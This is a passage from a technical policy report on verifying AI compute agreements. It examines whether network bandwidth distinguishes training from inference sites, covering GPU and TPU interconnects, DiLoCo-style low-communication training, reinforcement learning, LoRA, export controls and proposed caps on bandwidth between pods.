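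NVIDIA recommends the GB300 back-end network for training but calls it optional for "pure inference". At 576 GPUs, omitting it would save 44 switches, compared with the 11 that the front-end uses. NVIDIA sells the switches and the NICs, so its statement that one design suits both training and inference deserves some caution. Its advice that inference customers can do without the back-end is more credible because it goes against NVIDIA's own interest.

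### Google's training chip and the Virgo network

Google announced two chips in April 2026, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon" in November.

TPUs exchange data over the inter-chip interconnect (ICI), which does the same job as NVLink but joins many more chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a scale-up domain, which Google calls a superpod, of 9,600 TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional torus. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) reports 19.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) of scale-up bandwidth per chip. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* notes that Google adds both directions together, so each chip can send half of that, or 1,200 GB/s.

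Traffic between superpods uses Virgo, a new non-blocking back-end network with two layers of switches. Virgo joins more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and Google gives its total bandwidth as up to 47 million Gb/s, or about 350 Gb/s per chip. The per-chip figure is only rough because Google's total is bisection bandwidth, the amount of traffic that can pass between two halves of the network. ITPro and xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* both give 400 Gb/s per chip.

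Before Virgo, TPUs used Google's general data-centre network rather than a dedicated back-end network, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Virgo gives each chip up to four times the bandwidth of Ironwood, the previous generation, which implies about 100 Gb/s per Ironwood chip. For the older TPU v6e, Google Cloud lists four 200 Gb/s NICs for every eight chips, which is also 100 Gb/s per chip.

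Companies nevertheless trained some of the largest models on TPUs. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) lists training and serving Google's Gemini models among the uses of TPUs. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood TPUs, mainly for training but also for inference. An inspector who looked for a dedicated network with 400 Gb/s per accelerator would miss TPU training clusters.

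The slower network is workable because the scale-up domain is large. Ibarra and colleagues explain that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 can spread over a whole TPU domain without pipeline parallelism. When several domains train one model, they only need to exchange gradients.

Suppose four Ironwood domains train a dense model together, using about 16.8 million tokens per step, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Each domain processes 4.2 million tokens between exchanges. Each chip has a peak speed of 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If the chips reach about 40% of their peak, as Meta's GPUs did, the formula for gradient traffic gives an average of about 2.3 Gb/s per chip. An MoE model that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token would need 23 Gb/s per chip, which is well below 100 Gb/s.

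Google quadrupled the bandwidth with Virgo, and it attributes the network's bandwidth targets to the needs of training models with trillions of parameters (Vahdat, *Our eighth generation TPUs*). *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes bursts of training traffic that fill a link for less than a millisecond. Because of these bursts, average traffic understates the bandwidth an operator would buy, as it does for Meta's gradient exchanges. StorageReview argues that any oversubscription lengthens each training step, but Tencent's slowdown of at most 3% suggests that this claim is too strong.

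Google also uses its front-end network, Jupiter, for training. Jupiter connects accelerators to storage and general-purpose computers and, according to Siman-Tov and Singh, joins several sites for very large training runs. Gradients at Google may therefore travel over the network that an inspector would associate with users and storage.

### Google's inference chip and Boardfly

TPU 8i has the same scale-up bandwidth as TPU 8t, but its links form a different pattern, which Google calls Boardfly. Gupta and Mugazambi describe three levels:

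1. Four chips on a board form a ring, with 16 links to other boards.
2. Eight boards form a group of 32 chips, with direct copper links between all the boards.
3. Optical circuit switches, which redirect light between fibres, join 36 groups into a domain of 1,152 chips. Up to 1,024 of them are active at once.

Boardfly is designed to shorten the path between distant chips. In a torus, each dimension closes into a ring, so data never has to travel more than halfway round it. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, getting from one chip to another therefore takes up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Boardfly needs at most seven for the same number of chips. Google reports up to 50% lower latency for jobs that communicate heavily.

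This suits expert traffic, in which any chip may have to send a token to any other. A torus handles ring exchanges well but is slow at all-to-all traffic, as the formulas of McClure and colleagues show. However, Ibarra and colleagues report that for small expert messages, a TPU torus often has lower latency than NVLink, even though NVLink data passes through only one switch.

The number of chips in a domain and how they are linked would therefore distinguish Google's inference chip from its training chip, but the bandwidth per accelerator would not.

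Google's descriptions of TPU 8i don't state its back-end bandwidth, and accounts differ on which network connects one domain to another. Gupta and Mugazambi mention Virgo only in connection with TPU 8t, and xpu.pub describes it as the training network. StorageReview says Virgo connects both kinds of chip, and ITPro says it gives TPU 8i 40% lower latency. Siman-Tov and Singh report that improvement for TPUs in general and describe Virgo as suitable for both training and serving. TPU 8i can probably use Virgo, but none of these accounts establishes that each chip has 400 Gb/s of back-end bandwidth.

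In November, Google added two more versions. TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, and TPU 8tx puts the 8t training chip on a Boardfly network. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, Google intends TPU 8tx for confidential inference by governments and regulated companies, and pairs it with AMD processors. Google Cloud also recommends it for small-scale training. An inspector who recognised the 8t chip could not conclude that the site was for training. The Boardfly cabling would point towards inference but would not rule out training, and Google also recommends TPU 8i for reinforcement learning.

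Amazon Web Services also has separate lines of chips, Trainium and Inferentia. But TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026) reports a five-gigawatt agreement under which Anthropic will both train and run its Claude models on Trainium, so a chip's name is not a reliable guide to its use.

### How a large domain absorbs expert traffic

When all of a model's experts fit within one scale-up domain, the operator can give each copy of the model its own domain. Tokens then travel to and from their experts over NVLink or ICI, and the back-end network carries only the traffic between copies, if there is any.

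During decode, each of DeepSeek's GPUs sent an estimated 148 Gb/s of expert traffic. In a group of 18 servers with eight GPUs each, about 17/18 of this traffic has to leave the server if tokens are routed to experts at random, whereas in a rack of 72 GPUs, none of it has to leave the rack.

| DeepSeek-V3 decode, average per GPU | 18 servers of 8 GPUs | One rack of 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert traffic over NVLink | 8 Gb/s | 148 Gb/s |
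| Expert traffic over the back-end | 140 Gb/s | 0 |
| KV caches arriving from prefill | 3.8 Gb/s | 3.8 Gb/s |

The table assumes the speed of DeepSeek's H800s, and a GB300 is much faster. If each GPU generated ten times as many tokens per second, it would send 1,480 Gb/s of expert traffic. That is nearly twice what an 800 Gb/s NIC can carry, but about a fifth of the capacity of NVLink in a GB300 rack. Transferring the KV caches would take 38 Gb/s.

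Faster chips give operators a strong reason to keep experts inside the rack. Users also get faster answers. In DeepSeek's calculation, the maximum speed rose from about 67 to 1,200 tokens per second.

NVIDIA estimates that a B300 can hold roughly 120 billion parameters, so a rack of 72 could hold about 8.6 trillion if the operator left no memory for KV caches. TPU domains are larger, and Ibarra and colleagues expect domains of more than a thousand chips to allow wider expert parallelism than an NVL72.

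An inspector has to know the size of the scale-up domain before judging whether inference could account for a fast back-end network. On servers with eight GPUs, serving a large MoE model can account for 400 Gb/s per accelerator. On GB300 racks, serving the same model accounts for much less of the 800 Gb/s per accelerator.

### When the traffic leaves the domain

Some inference jobs still need more than one rack. A model may be too large for one rack's memory, or the operator may want to spread its experts across more GPUs.

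If an operator spreads DeepSeek-V3 over two racks, on average four of each token's eight experts will be in the other rack. At DeepSeek's decode speed, sending four separate copies of every token would take about 74 Gb/s per GPU. If each GPU sent one copy and got back one sum of the experts' outputs, as in DeepSeek's prefill between servers, it would need only about 18 Gb/s but would add some delay. At ten times the speed, the two methods would need 740 and 185 Gb/s. An 800 Gb/s NIC could therefore be useful for inference that spans two racks, but software that sends only one copy needs far less bandwidth.

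**Long contexts** fill the rack's memory with KV caches. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, for a total of 20.7 TB. DeepSeek-V3's parameters leave 20 TB of that free. A model like this needs a batch of roughly 5,000 conversations to keep its experts in full use, by the estimate for an A100. At 70 KB per token, the caches for 5,000 conversations fill the remaining memory when the average conversation reaches about 57,000 tokens.

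Beyond that length, the operator could enlarge the batch again by spreading the experts over more racks, but the gain would be small. For each new token, the GPUs would already read up to 20 TB of KV caches and only 0.67 TB of parameters, so sharing the parameters among more conversations would save little time. Separate copies of the model in separate racks would perform nearly as well and need no expert traffic between racks. Long contexts are therefore a weaker reason for a fast back-end than they first appear, unless the caches have to move.

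**Separate prefill racks** do have to send their KV caches to the decode racks. Google has run prefill and decode separately for Gemini for years, according to Ibarra and colleagues. One GPU sent 5.6 Gb/s of KV cache for DeepSeek-V3, so a GPU ten times as fast would send 56 Gb/s. The front-end network of a GB300 rack provides 200 Gb/s per GPU, which would be enough for this traffic on average. Bursts and agents with large stored caches would leave less margin.

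Splitting attention from experts could produce much more traffic between racks. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) discuss this split in *Nvidia*, alongside the Groq LPX, a rack of inference chips that NVIDIA announced in March 2026. If the GPUs and the Groq chips are in separate racks, even a large NVLink domain for the GPUs would not contain the expert traffic, and the operator would need a fast link between the racks.

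Patel and colleagues list two planned NVIDIA systems, the Rubin Ultra NVL576 and the Feynman NVL1152, that extend the scale-up network across several racks. If operators adopt them, fewer models will need the back-end network for expert traffic.

### Training inside one domain

Large domains also make the lack of a back-end network weaker evidence against training, because a domain with thousands of accelerators can train a large model by itself. NVIDIA's statement that a site without a back-end network cannot train models applies to servers with eight GPUs.

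The next table estimates how long a single domain with no back-end network, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations.

| Scale-up domain | Peak operations per second | Number format | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72, 72 GPUs | 1.1 × 10^18 | 4-bit | 27 days |
| TPU 8i, 1,024 active chips | 10.3 × 10^18 | 4-bit | 2.8 days |
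| Ironwood, 9,216 chips | 42.5 × 10^18 | 8-bit | 16 hours |
| TPU 8t, 9,600 chips | 121 × 10^18 | 4-bit | 5.7 hours |

The times for 4-bit arithmetic are optimistic because, according to xpu.pub, training uses this format less often than inference does, and a more precise format could double the time or more. Even then, one domain of Google's inference chips would pass the limit in about a week. An inspector who cleared a site because it had no back-end network would make a serious mistake if the site contained TPUs.

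Such a domain could not match the largest training clusters, which still need a network to join many domains. Not having a back-end network therefore limits the size of a training run, but the limit depends on the scale-up domain and has risen a lot since eight-GPU domains were the norm.

### One network for both jobs

Even where inference does not need a back-end network, many operators have reasons to install one.

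One reason to install a network fast enough for training in servers used for inference is that demand changes. DeepSeek moved servers from inference to research and training each night. This is better evidence than a vendor's claim of flexibility because it shows what an operator did with its own machines. Without a network fast enough for training, those servers would have been much less useful at night.

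Vahdat notes that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google has to anticipate demand years ahead when it designs a chip. A company that orders a data centre also has to guess its future needs. It may plan to train on its newest accelerators and move them to inference when the next generation arrives. A cluster used only for serving would then still have its original training network. Since adding this network later is disruptive, an operator who might train models has reason to install it at the start.

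Resale is another reason. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities, and some of them install the chips in their own data centres. Some of the largest customers could not use the chips if the network were too slow for training.

Google also rents out NVIDIA's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Google will offer Vera Rubin NVL72 systems on the same Virgo network that it built for TPU training, and StorageReview reports that the network can connect up to 80,000 of these GPUs at one site. Some customers will presumably use the GPUs only for inference, and their traffic would then run over a network whose bandwidth Google chose for training.

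Specialised systems could reverse this trend. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told ITPro that the company expected customers to want separate systems for training and inference. Google advertises up to 80% more inference per dollar on TPU 8i than on Ironwood, and up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar on TPU 8t. Google has an interest in selling both chips, but savings of that size would matter to any operator with steady demand for either training or inference, and that operator would lose little by buying a network suited only to that work.

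Even so, the specialised machines are not limited to one kind of work. Vahdat writes that both chips "can run various workloads", and Gupta and Mugazambi describe both as supporting every stage of a model's life, from training to serving. For smaller operators and those that rent out their capacity, a general-purpose system will often remain the safer purchase.

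## Training that needs little back-end bandwidth

An inspector who looks for a fast back-end network can also wrongly clear a site that is training a large model. One very large scale-up domain can train such a model without a fast back-end network. Groups of ordinary servers connected by slow links can also train a model together if they exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, which is called low-communication training. Reinforcement learning needs little bandwidth because much of its work is generating text.

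### How DiLoCo works

Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients at every step, which makes it impractical over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way over internet connections.

The best-known alternative is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Its designers at Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide the accelerators into workers, each with its own copy of the model. Training then repeats five steps:

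1. All workers start from the same parameters.
2. Each worker trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, for example 500.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference contains all the changes from its 500 steps.
4. The workers average their differences.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting parameters and carries over part of the previous updates as momentum. Every worker gets the result.

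The difference has one number for each parameter, so one exchange moves as much data as an ordinary gradient exchange. The saving comes from exchanging less often and from using fewer bits per number. If the workers exchange every H steps and send b bits per number instead of 16:

average bandwidth ≈ ordinary bandwidth × 1/H × b/16

Suppose the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B were split into eight workers of 2,048 GPUs each. The GPUs within each worker would still exchange gradients at every step. The traffic between workers would depend on H and b as follows.

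| Exchange between eight workers | Data each worker sends | Time between exchanges | Average bandwidth per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 1,418 GB | 6.2 seconds | 1,830 Gb/s |
| Every 24 steps, 16 bits | 1,418 GB | 2.5 minutes | 76 Gb/s |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 1,418 GB | 52 minutes | 3.7 Gb/s |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 354 GB | 52 minutes | 0.9 Gb/s |

The 2,048 GPUs in the last row together use less than 0.25% of the bandwidth that Meta installed for a single GPU. Published DiLoCo runs are much smaller than this example, so the table shows the traffic but not how good the model would be.

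These figures are averages, and the basic method sends everything at once while the workers wait. With 16-bit numbers and an exchange every 500 steps, each worker would need about 73 Gb/s to keep the wait to 5% of the training time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the accelerators keep computing.

Google's newest version of DiLoCo also stops workers from waiting for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 fragments and exchanges each one every 24 steps, so a worker sends one fragment per step. A central program running on CPUs merges the fragments that have arrived and leaves out workers that are late or have failed.

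The method's main purpose is to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a system of eight workers did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism, even though the latter could also continue without the failed chips. An operator may therefore choose such a method for reliability, even at a site with a fast network.

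### What the savings cost in quality

The longer workers train alone, the more their models diverge and the less effective averaging them becomes. When Douillard, Feng and colleagues lengthened the interval between averaging from 50 to 1,000 steps, perplexity (which is lower when a model predicts text better) rose by only 2.9%.

The penalty was larger in some later tests. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), going from 128 to 512 local steps cut DiLoCo's traffic to a quarter but raised perplexity by 3% with two workers and by 8% with four. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says that, for the same amount of computation, the final model generally gets worse as the number of workers or local steps increases.

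The data sent during training can be compressed up to a point with little effect on the model's error. Google found that sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised a 2-billion-parameter model's error on new text by 0.09%, while sending 2 bits raised it by 32%.

The number of bits that training needs per number varies by model and method. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance optical fibre. A tiny model trained to completion needed 5 bits per number, while a language model with 70 million parameters got through its early training with 1 bit. Reddy concludes only that the requirement lies between 1 and 5 bits, and notes that nobody has measured it for a language model late in training.

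Some methods use much less bandwidth by sending only the largest changes in each update. Each worker keeps the changes it has not sent and adds them to the next update, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. This technique, called error feedback, made possible the largest completed training run over the internet.

### The largest runs so far

In 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of up to 400 million parameters. Eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. A year later, INTELLECT-1 scaled the method to 10 billion parameters. The table compares it with two runs from 2026 and with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way. The number of operations is calculated as six per parameter per token.

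| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Accelerators | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10^20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | up to 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10^25 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the most important of these for a verifier. It describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Up to 20 workers took part at a time, each usually a single server with eight B200 GPUs. Each worker trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and the workers then took 70 seconds on average to exchange updates, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5% of the time.

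To compress an update, each worker divided it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits per block instead of the 131,072 needed at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction.

The paper's figures for the connections are not quite consistent. It gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With this compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, and a worker has to download up to 19 of them, or 37 GB, which would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The 70-second average makes sense if the limits apply to each GPU or are in megabytes per second, in which case a server received roughly 4 Gb/s during the exchange. Averaged over the whole round, this is only about 0.03 Gb/s per GPU.

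The resulting model, Covenant-72B, is respectable but not at the frontier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing scores 25%, it answered 67.1% correctly and INTELLECT-1 answered 32.7%. LLM360 K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, two older models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, scored 65.5% and 65.6%. Covenant-72B was weaker than both on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. The models differ in their training data and number of tokens, so the scores can't show how much the slow connections reduced quality.

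Google's experiments are better controlled, though the models are smaller. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on image benchmarks, against 67.8% and 56.2% with data parallelism. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight workers in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) puts the bandwidth between regions at 2 to 5 Gb/s. Training ran at about the same speed as when all the workers were in one data centre.

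Douillard adds that the run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. That speedup means little, because Google made no effort to provide more bandwidth for the conventional method, and its paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived. In a more informative simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centres, data parallelism needed 198 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gb/s with 16-bit numbers and 0.84 Gb/s with 4-bit numbers, so most of the saving came from the schedule and the overlap with computation. Those figures assume one-second steps. With five-second steps, which are closer to those of large models, data parallelism needed only 40 Gb/s.

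Covenant-72B used about an eightieth of the computation of Llama 3.1 405B, so it is no evidence that a frontier model could be trained this way. But it used almost half of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations and nearly 50 times the treaty's reporting threshold. An inspector therefore can't rule out training at that scale just because there is no fast network between servers.

### Each worker needs a full copy of the model

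Memory is the main constraint on DiLoCo and most of its relatives. Every worker trains the entire model, so it has to hold all the parameters along with the other data that training requires. A common arrangement takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and the optimiser's two running averages. For 72 billion parameters, this comes to 1.15 TB. The eight B200s in a Covenant server have about 1.4 TB of memory. Lidin and colleagues also had to store the record of unsent changes, so they moved data out of GPU memory whenever the current phase of training didn't need it.

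The table gives the largest model that each worker could hold at 16 bytes per parameter. The practical limits are lower because training also needs memory for activations. The memory figure for the TPU 8t domain is from Vahdat.

| Worker | Memory | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 40 billion parameters |
| Server with 8 B200s | 1.4 TB | 90 billion |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 20.7 TB | 1.3 trillion |
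| TPU 8t domain, 9,600 chips | 2,000 TB | 125 trillion |

If the model fits in one scale-up domain, the worker needs no back-end network. A larger model needs a worker that spans several domains connected by a fast network. Rack-scale systems have therefore made low-communication training practical for much larger models, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

An operator also can't keep adding workers to make up for their small size. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found little benefit beyond eight workers. In Google's tests of a 2-billion-parameter model, going from eight to 16 workers left the average score on text benchmarks unchanged but lowered the score on image benchmarks from 37.6% to 33.6%. Google expects a smaller decline in larger models. But a developer limited to 16 workers would need 1,024 GPUs in each to use 16,384 in total, and on NVIDIA's current systems a worker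 of that size needs a back-end network. A frontier run with DiLoCo would therefore still use fast networks, but each would connect about a thousand accelerators instead of the whole cluster.

Researchers are trying to remove the memory constraint by splitting the model between workers. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), DiLoCoX combines DiLoCo with such a split, and its developers report using it to train a 107-billion-parameter model on poorly connected clusters. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use less memory than existing methods, which train the entire model on every node.

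*Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes the most extreme example, in which the company Macrocosmos divided a model into 16 blocks of layers and gave each block to a single A100. Three of these 16-GPU chains ran in parallel, with the 48 GPUs spread over five data centres. As in ordinary pipeline parallelism, the GPUs had to exchange activations constantly. Macrocosmos changed the model to shrink each transfer from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB, small enough for connections with a median upload speed of 0.86 Gb/s. The GPUs trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place.

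Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days because of the cost and presents it as a demonstration of the system. At 9,000 tokens per second, the run would have needed almost four years to process as many tokens as Covenant-72B was trained on. It is also too early to say whether compressing the activations so heavily harms the finished model.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Coding tasks suit this method because software can test the answers.

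Generating the answers and scoring them with a model are both ordinary inference, and together they usually take most of the accelerators' time. At the speeds estimated earlier for DeepSeek-V3, a GPU generates 1,850 tokens per second and trains on about 1,600, so generating an answer takes nearly as long as training on it once. Scoring takes additional time. Developers also discard many answers that the model can't learn from, for example when every attempt at a task succeeded.

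The accelerators that generate answers don't need to exchange gradients. They need a new copy of the parameters from time to time, so that the answers come from a recent version of the model. Suppose a replica of 72 GPUs receives all 671 GB of DeepSeek-V3's parameters every ten minutes:

- for the whole replica: 671 GB × 8 ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 9 Gb/s
- for each GPU: 9 Gb/s ÷ 72 ≈ 0.12 Gb/s

With an update every minute, the average would be 1.2 Gb/s per GPU. If the replica stopped work during each transfer and the operator accepted a ten-second pause, each GPU would need 7.5 Gb/s. Traffic in the other direction is only roughly 1 MB/s, even at eight bytes per token, because the 72 GPUs together generate about 133,000 tokens per second.

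The front-end network in NVIDIA's B300 design could carry all of this traffic with plenty of capacity to spare. A replica that spreads its experts over several servers would still need a fast network for its expert traffic, as it would when serving users. The accelerators that update the model still run an ordinary training job, but they are only part of the project's hardware and can be in a different building or city from the rest.

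An inspector who visits the machines that generate answers will therefore find an inference site, with whatever network the model needs for inference. Google recommends TPU 8i for both inference and reinforcement learning, and Vahdat mentions open-source software for reinforcement learning on Google's new chips. Companies including Prime Intellect and Nous Research have already trained models with billions of parameters over the internet, and Epoch AI lists reinforcement learning as one of the three main ways to do this.

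How much this matters depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, which developers rarely publish. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that the stages after pretraining had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining for its V3.2 model. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computation in a hypothetical future 10-gigawatt training run to go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data, both of which are easier to spread across sites than pretraining. If that is right, a growing share of training will use networks like those used for inference.

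### Fine-tuning a few weights

Fine-tuning an existing model can need even less bandwidth, because the developer doesn't have to change all of its parameters (also called weights). The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each of the model's large matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, so it takes far fewer numbers to describe than the full matrix.

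A square matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, for example, has 268 million weights. Two thin matrices, one 16,384 by 16 and the other 16 by 16,384, have 524,288 between them, or 512 times fewer. The GPUs exchange gradients only for the thin matrices. If every matrix in the Llama example shrank by the same factor, average gradient traffic would fall from 16 Gb/s per GPU to about 0.05 Gb/s, allowing for each step being about a third shorter.

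LoRA also saves memory. The original weights need two bytes each instead of 16, so a server can fine-tune a model up to about eight times as large as one it could fully train. The server with eight B200s can fine-tune a model of up to around 700 billion parameters with no traffic to other servers. In reinforcement learning, a developer who uses LoRA can send out the small matrices instead of a complete copy of the model.

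LoRA adapts an already trained model, and developers don't use it to pretrain large models. A rule against large new training runs would therefore be only slightly weaker if inspectors couldn't detect LoRA. A rule that also forbids modifying existing models would need other evidence, because this kind of fine-tuning leaves almost no trace in the back-end network's design or traffic.

### The export-control threshold on chip links

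US export controls have already tried to restrict AI development by limiting bandwidth. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling certain advanced chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it met a minimum level of computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions and all of the chip's connections except those to memory.

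NVIDIA then designed the H800 for the Chinese market. It matched the H100's speed on AI arithmetic, but its NVLink ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s, so it needed no export licence. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips, using more than 3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek adapted its training to the slower links by avoiding tensor parallelism, which puts the most traffic on NVLink, and relying on expert and pipeline parallelism instead. It also gave every GPU its own 400 Gb/s NIC, which the rule didn't restrict. The limit probably made training harder and the engineering more expensive, but it didn't stop a skilled team from training one of the best models of its time.

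In October 2023, the department dropped the bandwidth condition. The new rule used computing performance and performance per unit of chip area, and it covered the H800. NVIDIA made the opposite compromise in its next chip for China, the H20, which had much less computing power than the H100 but the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

In April 2025, the US government brought bandwidth back into its export controls. According to NVIDIA's filing with the US securities regulator, the government told the company that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that such chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

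All of these terms apply to a chip and its own links, not to the NICs and switches of a data centre. DeepSeek's cluster had a complete back-end network of the kind that inspectors would associate with training. The H800 therefore shows how well engineers can work around one slow link when they have another fast one, but not how they would manage if both were slow.

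## Proposals to cap bandwidth between groups of accelerators

A fast network is poor evidence of training because operators often install more bandwidth than their work needs. Several proposals would therefore limit bandwidth rather than only treat it as a sign of training. Accelerators would keep their fast links within a group, called a pod, and inspectors would check that very little data could pass between pods. Ideally, this cap, called an interconnect limit, would let prompts and answers through but stop a training run from spreading over many pods.

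### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped chip-link bandwidth from its export controls in October 2023, it also asked for comments on capping bandwidth between groups of accelerators. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) gives the example of a product with up to 256 accelerators. They could exchange data with each other at high speed, but the product could send or receive no more than 1 GB/s to or from anything outside it. The devices would identify each other by cryptographic signatures, with the keys in tamper-proof hardware. BIS suggested exempting such products from the controls, since buyers could use them to train small and medium-sized models but, it hoped, not the largest ones.

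Kulp and colleagues named this idea "fixed set" in 2024. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it, each chip is allowed to connect only with the other chips in its pod. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. Chips in large clusters often fail, so the operator needs a secure way to replace them.

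The same work describes an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and works with only a limited number of them. A regulator can raise or lower that limit later without rebuilding the pod.

Both versions rely on security features in the chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the possible conditions for exporting chips, but warns that some of the listed mechanisms may take years to develop securely.

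Scher and Thiergart avoid this delay by putting the limit in the network equipment, so it also works with existing chips. Their device has a physical switch with two positions, for example 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s. Inspectors and security cameras can check its position without seeing the operator's code, data or model weights. The limit is easy to reverse. This is useful if large training runs become safe, but it also makes it easy for a country to abandon the agreement.

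### How much bandwidth tokens need

The 1 Mb/s figure comes from a comparison of tokens with gradients. Scher and Thiergart use pods of 128 H100s, the size of one replica in the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. For a whole pod, this gives:

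5,000 tokens/s × (128 ÷ 16) × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 KB/s

Answers need less bandwidth than prompts, because a pod generates fewer tokens per second during decode than it reads during prefill. In ordinary training, the same pod would exchange 131 GB/s of gradients, about 1.5 million times as much.

Low-communication training narrows the gap between training and inference traffic. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces training traffic to 13.1 MB/s per pod, still about 150 times the token traffic. A cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, would allow the token traffic but make training roughly 100 times slower.

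The assumed 10,000-fold saving is a rough but reasonably cautious guess. Covenant-72B, the largest completed training run over the internet, exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 73-fold relative to 16-bit numbers, for a total saving of about 2,200-fold. With that saving, the Llama run would take nearly 500 times as long under the cap.

Scher and Thiergart also consider a developer who claims to run inference on 128 separate pods but trains one very deep model across all of them by pipeline parallelism. If the model were unusually narrow, passing only 5,000 numbers per token between layers, each token would require sending 10 KB. The cap would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Meta's Llama run processed 2.6 million tokens per second on the same number of GPUs.

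A permanent 1 Mb/s cap would make the pods almost unusable, because loading the 812 GB model would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose switching to high bandwidth occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. A developer might try to exchange training updates then. But at the speed of the Llama run, each pod would complete about 28,000 training steps in 48 hours, far more than the 2,000 steps in the longest interval between exchanges that DiLoCo's designers tested.

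### A test on four GPUs

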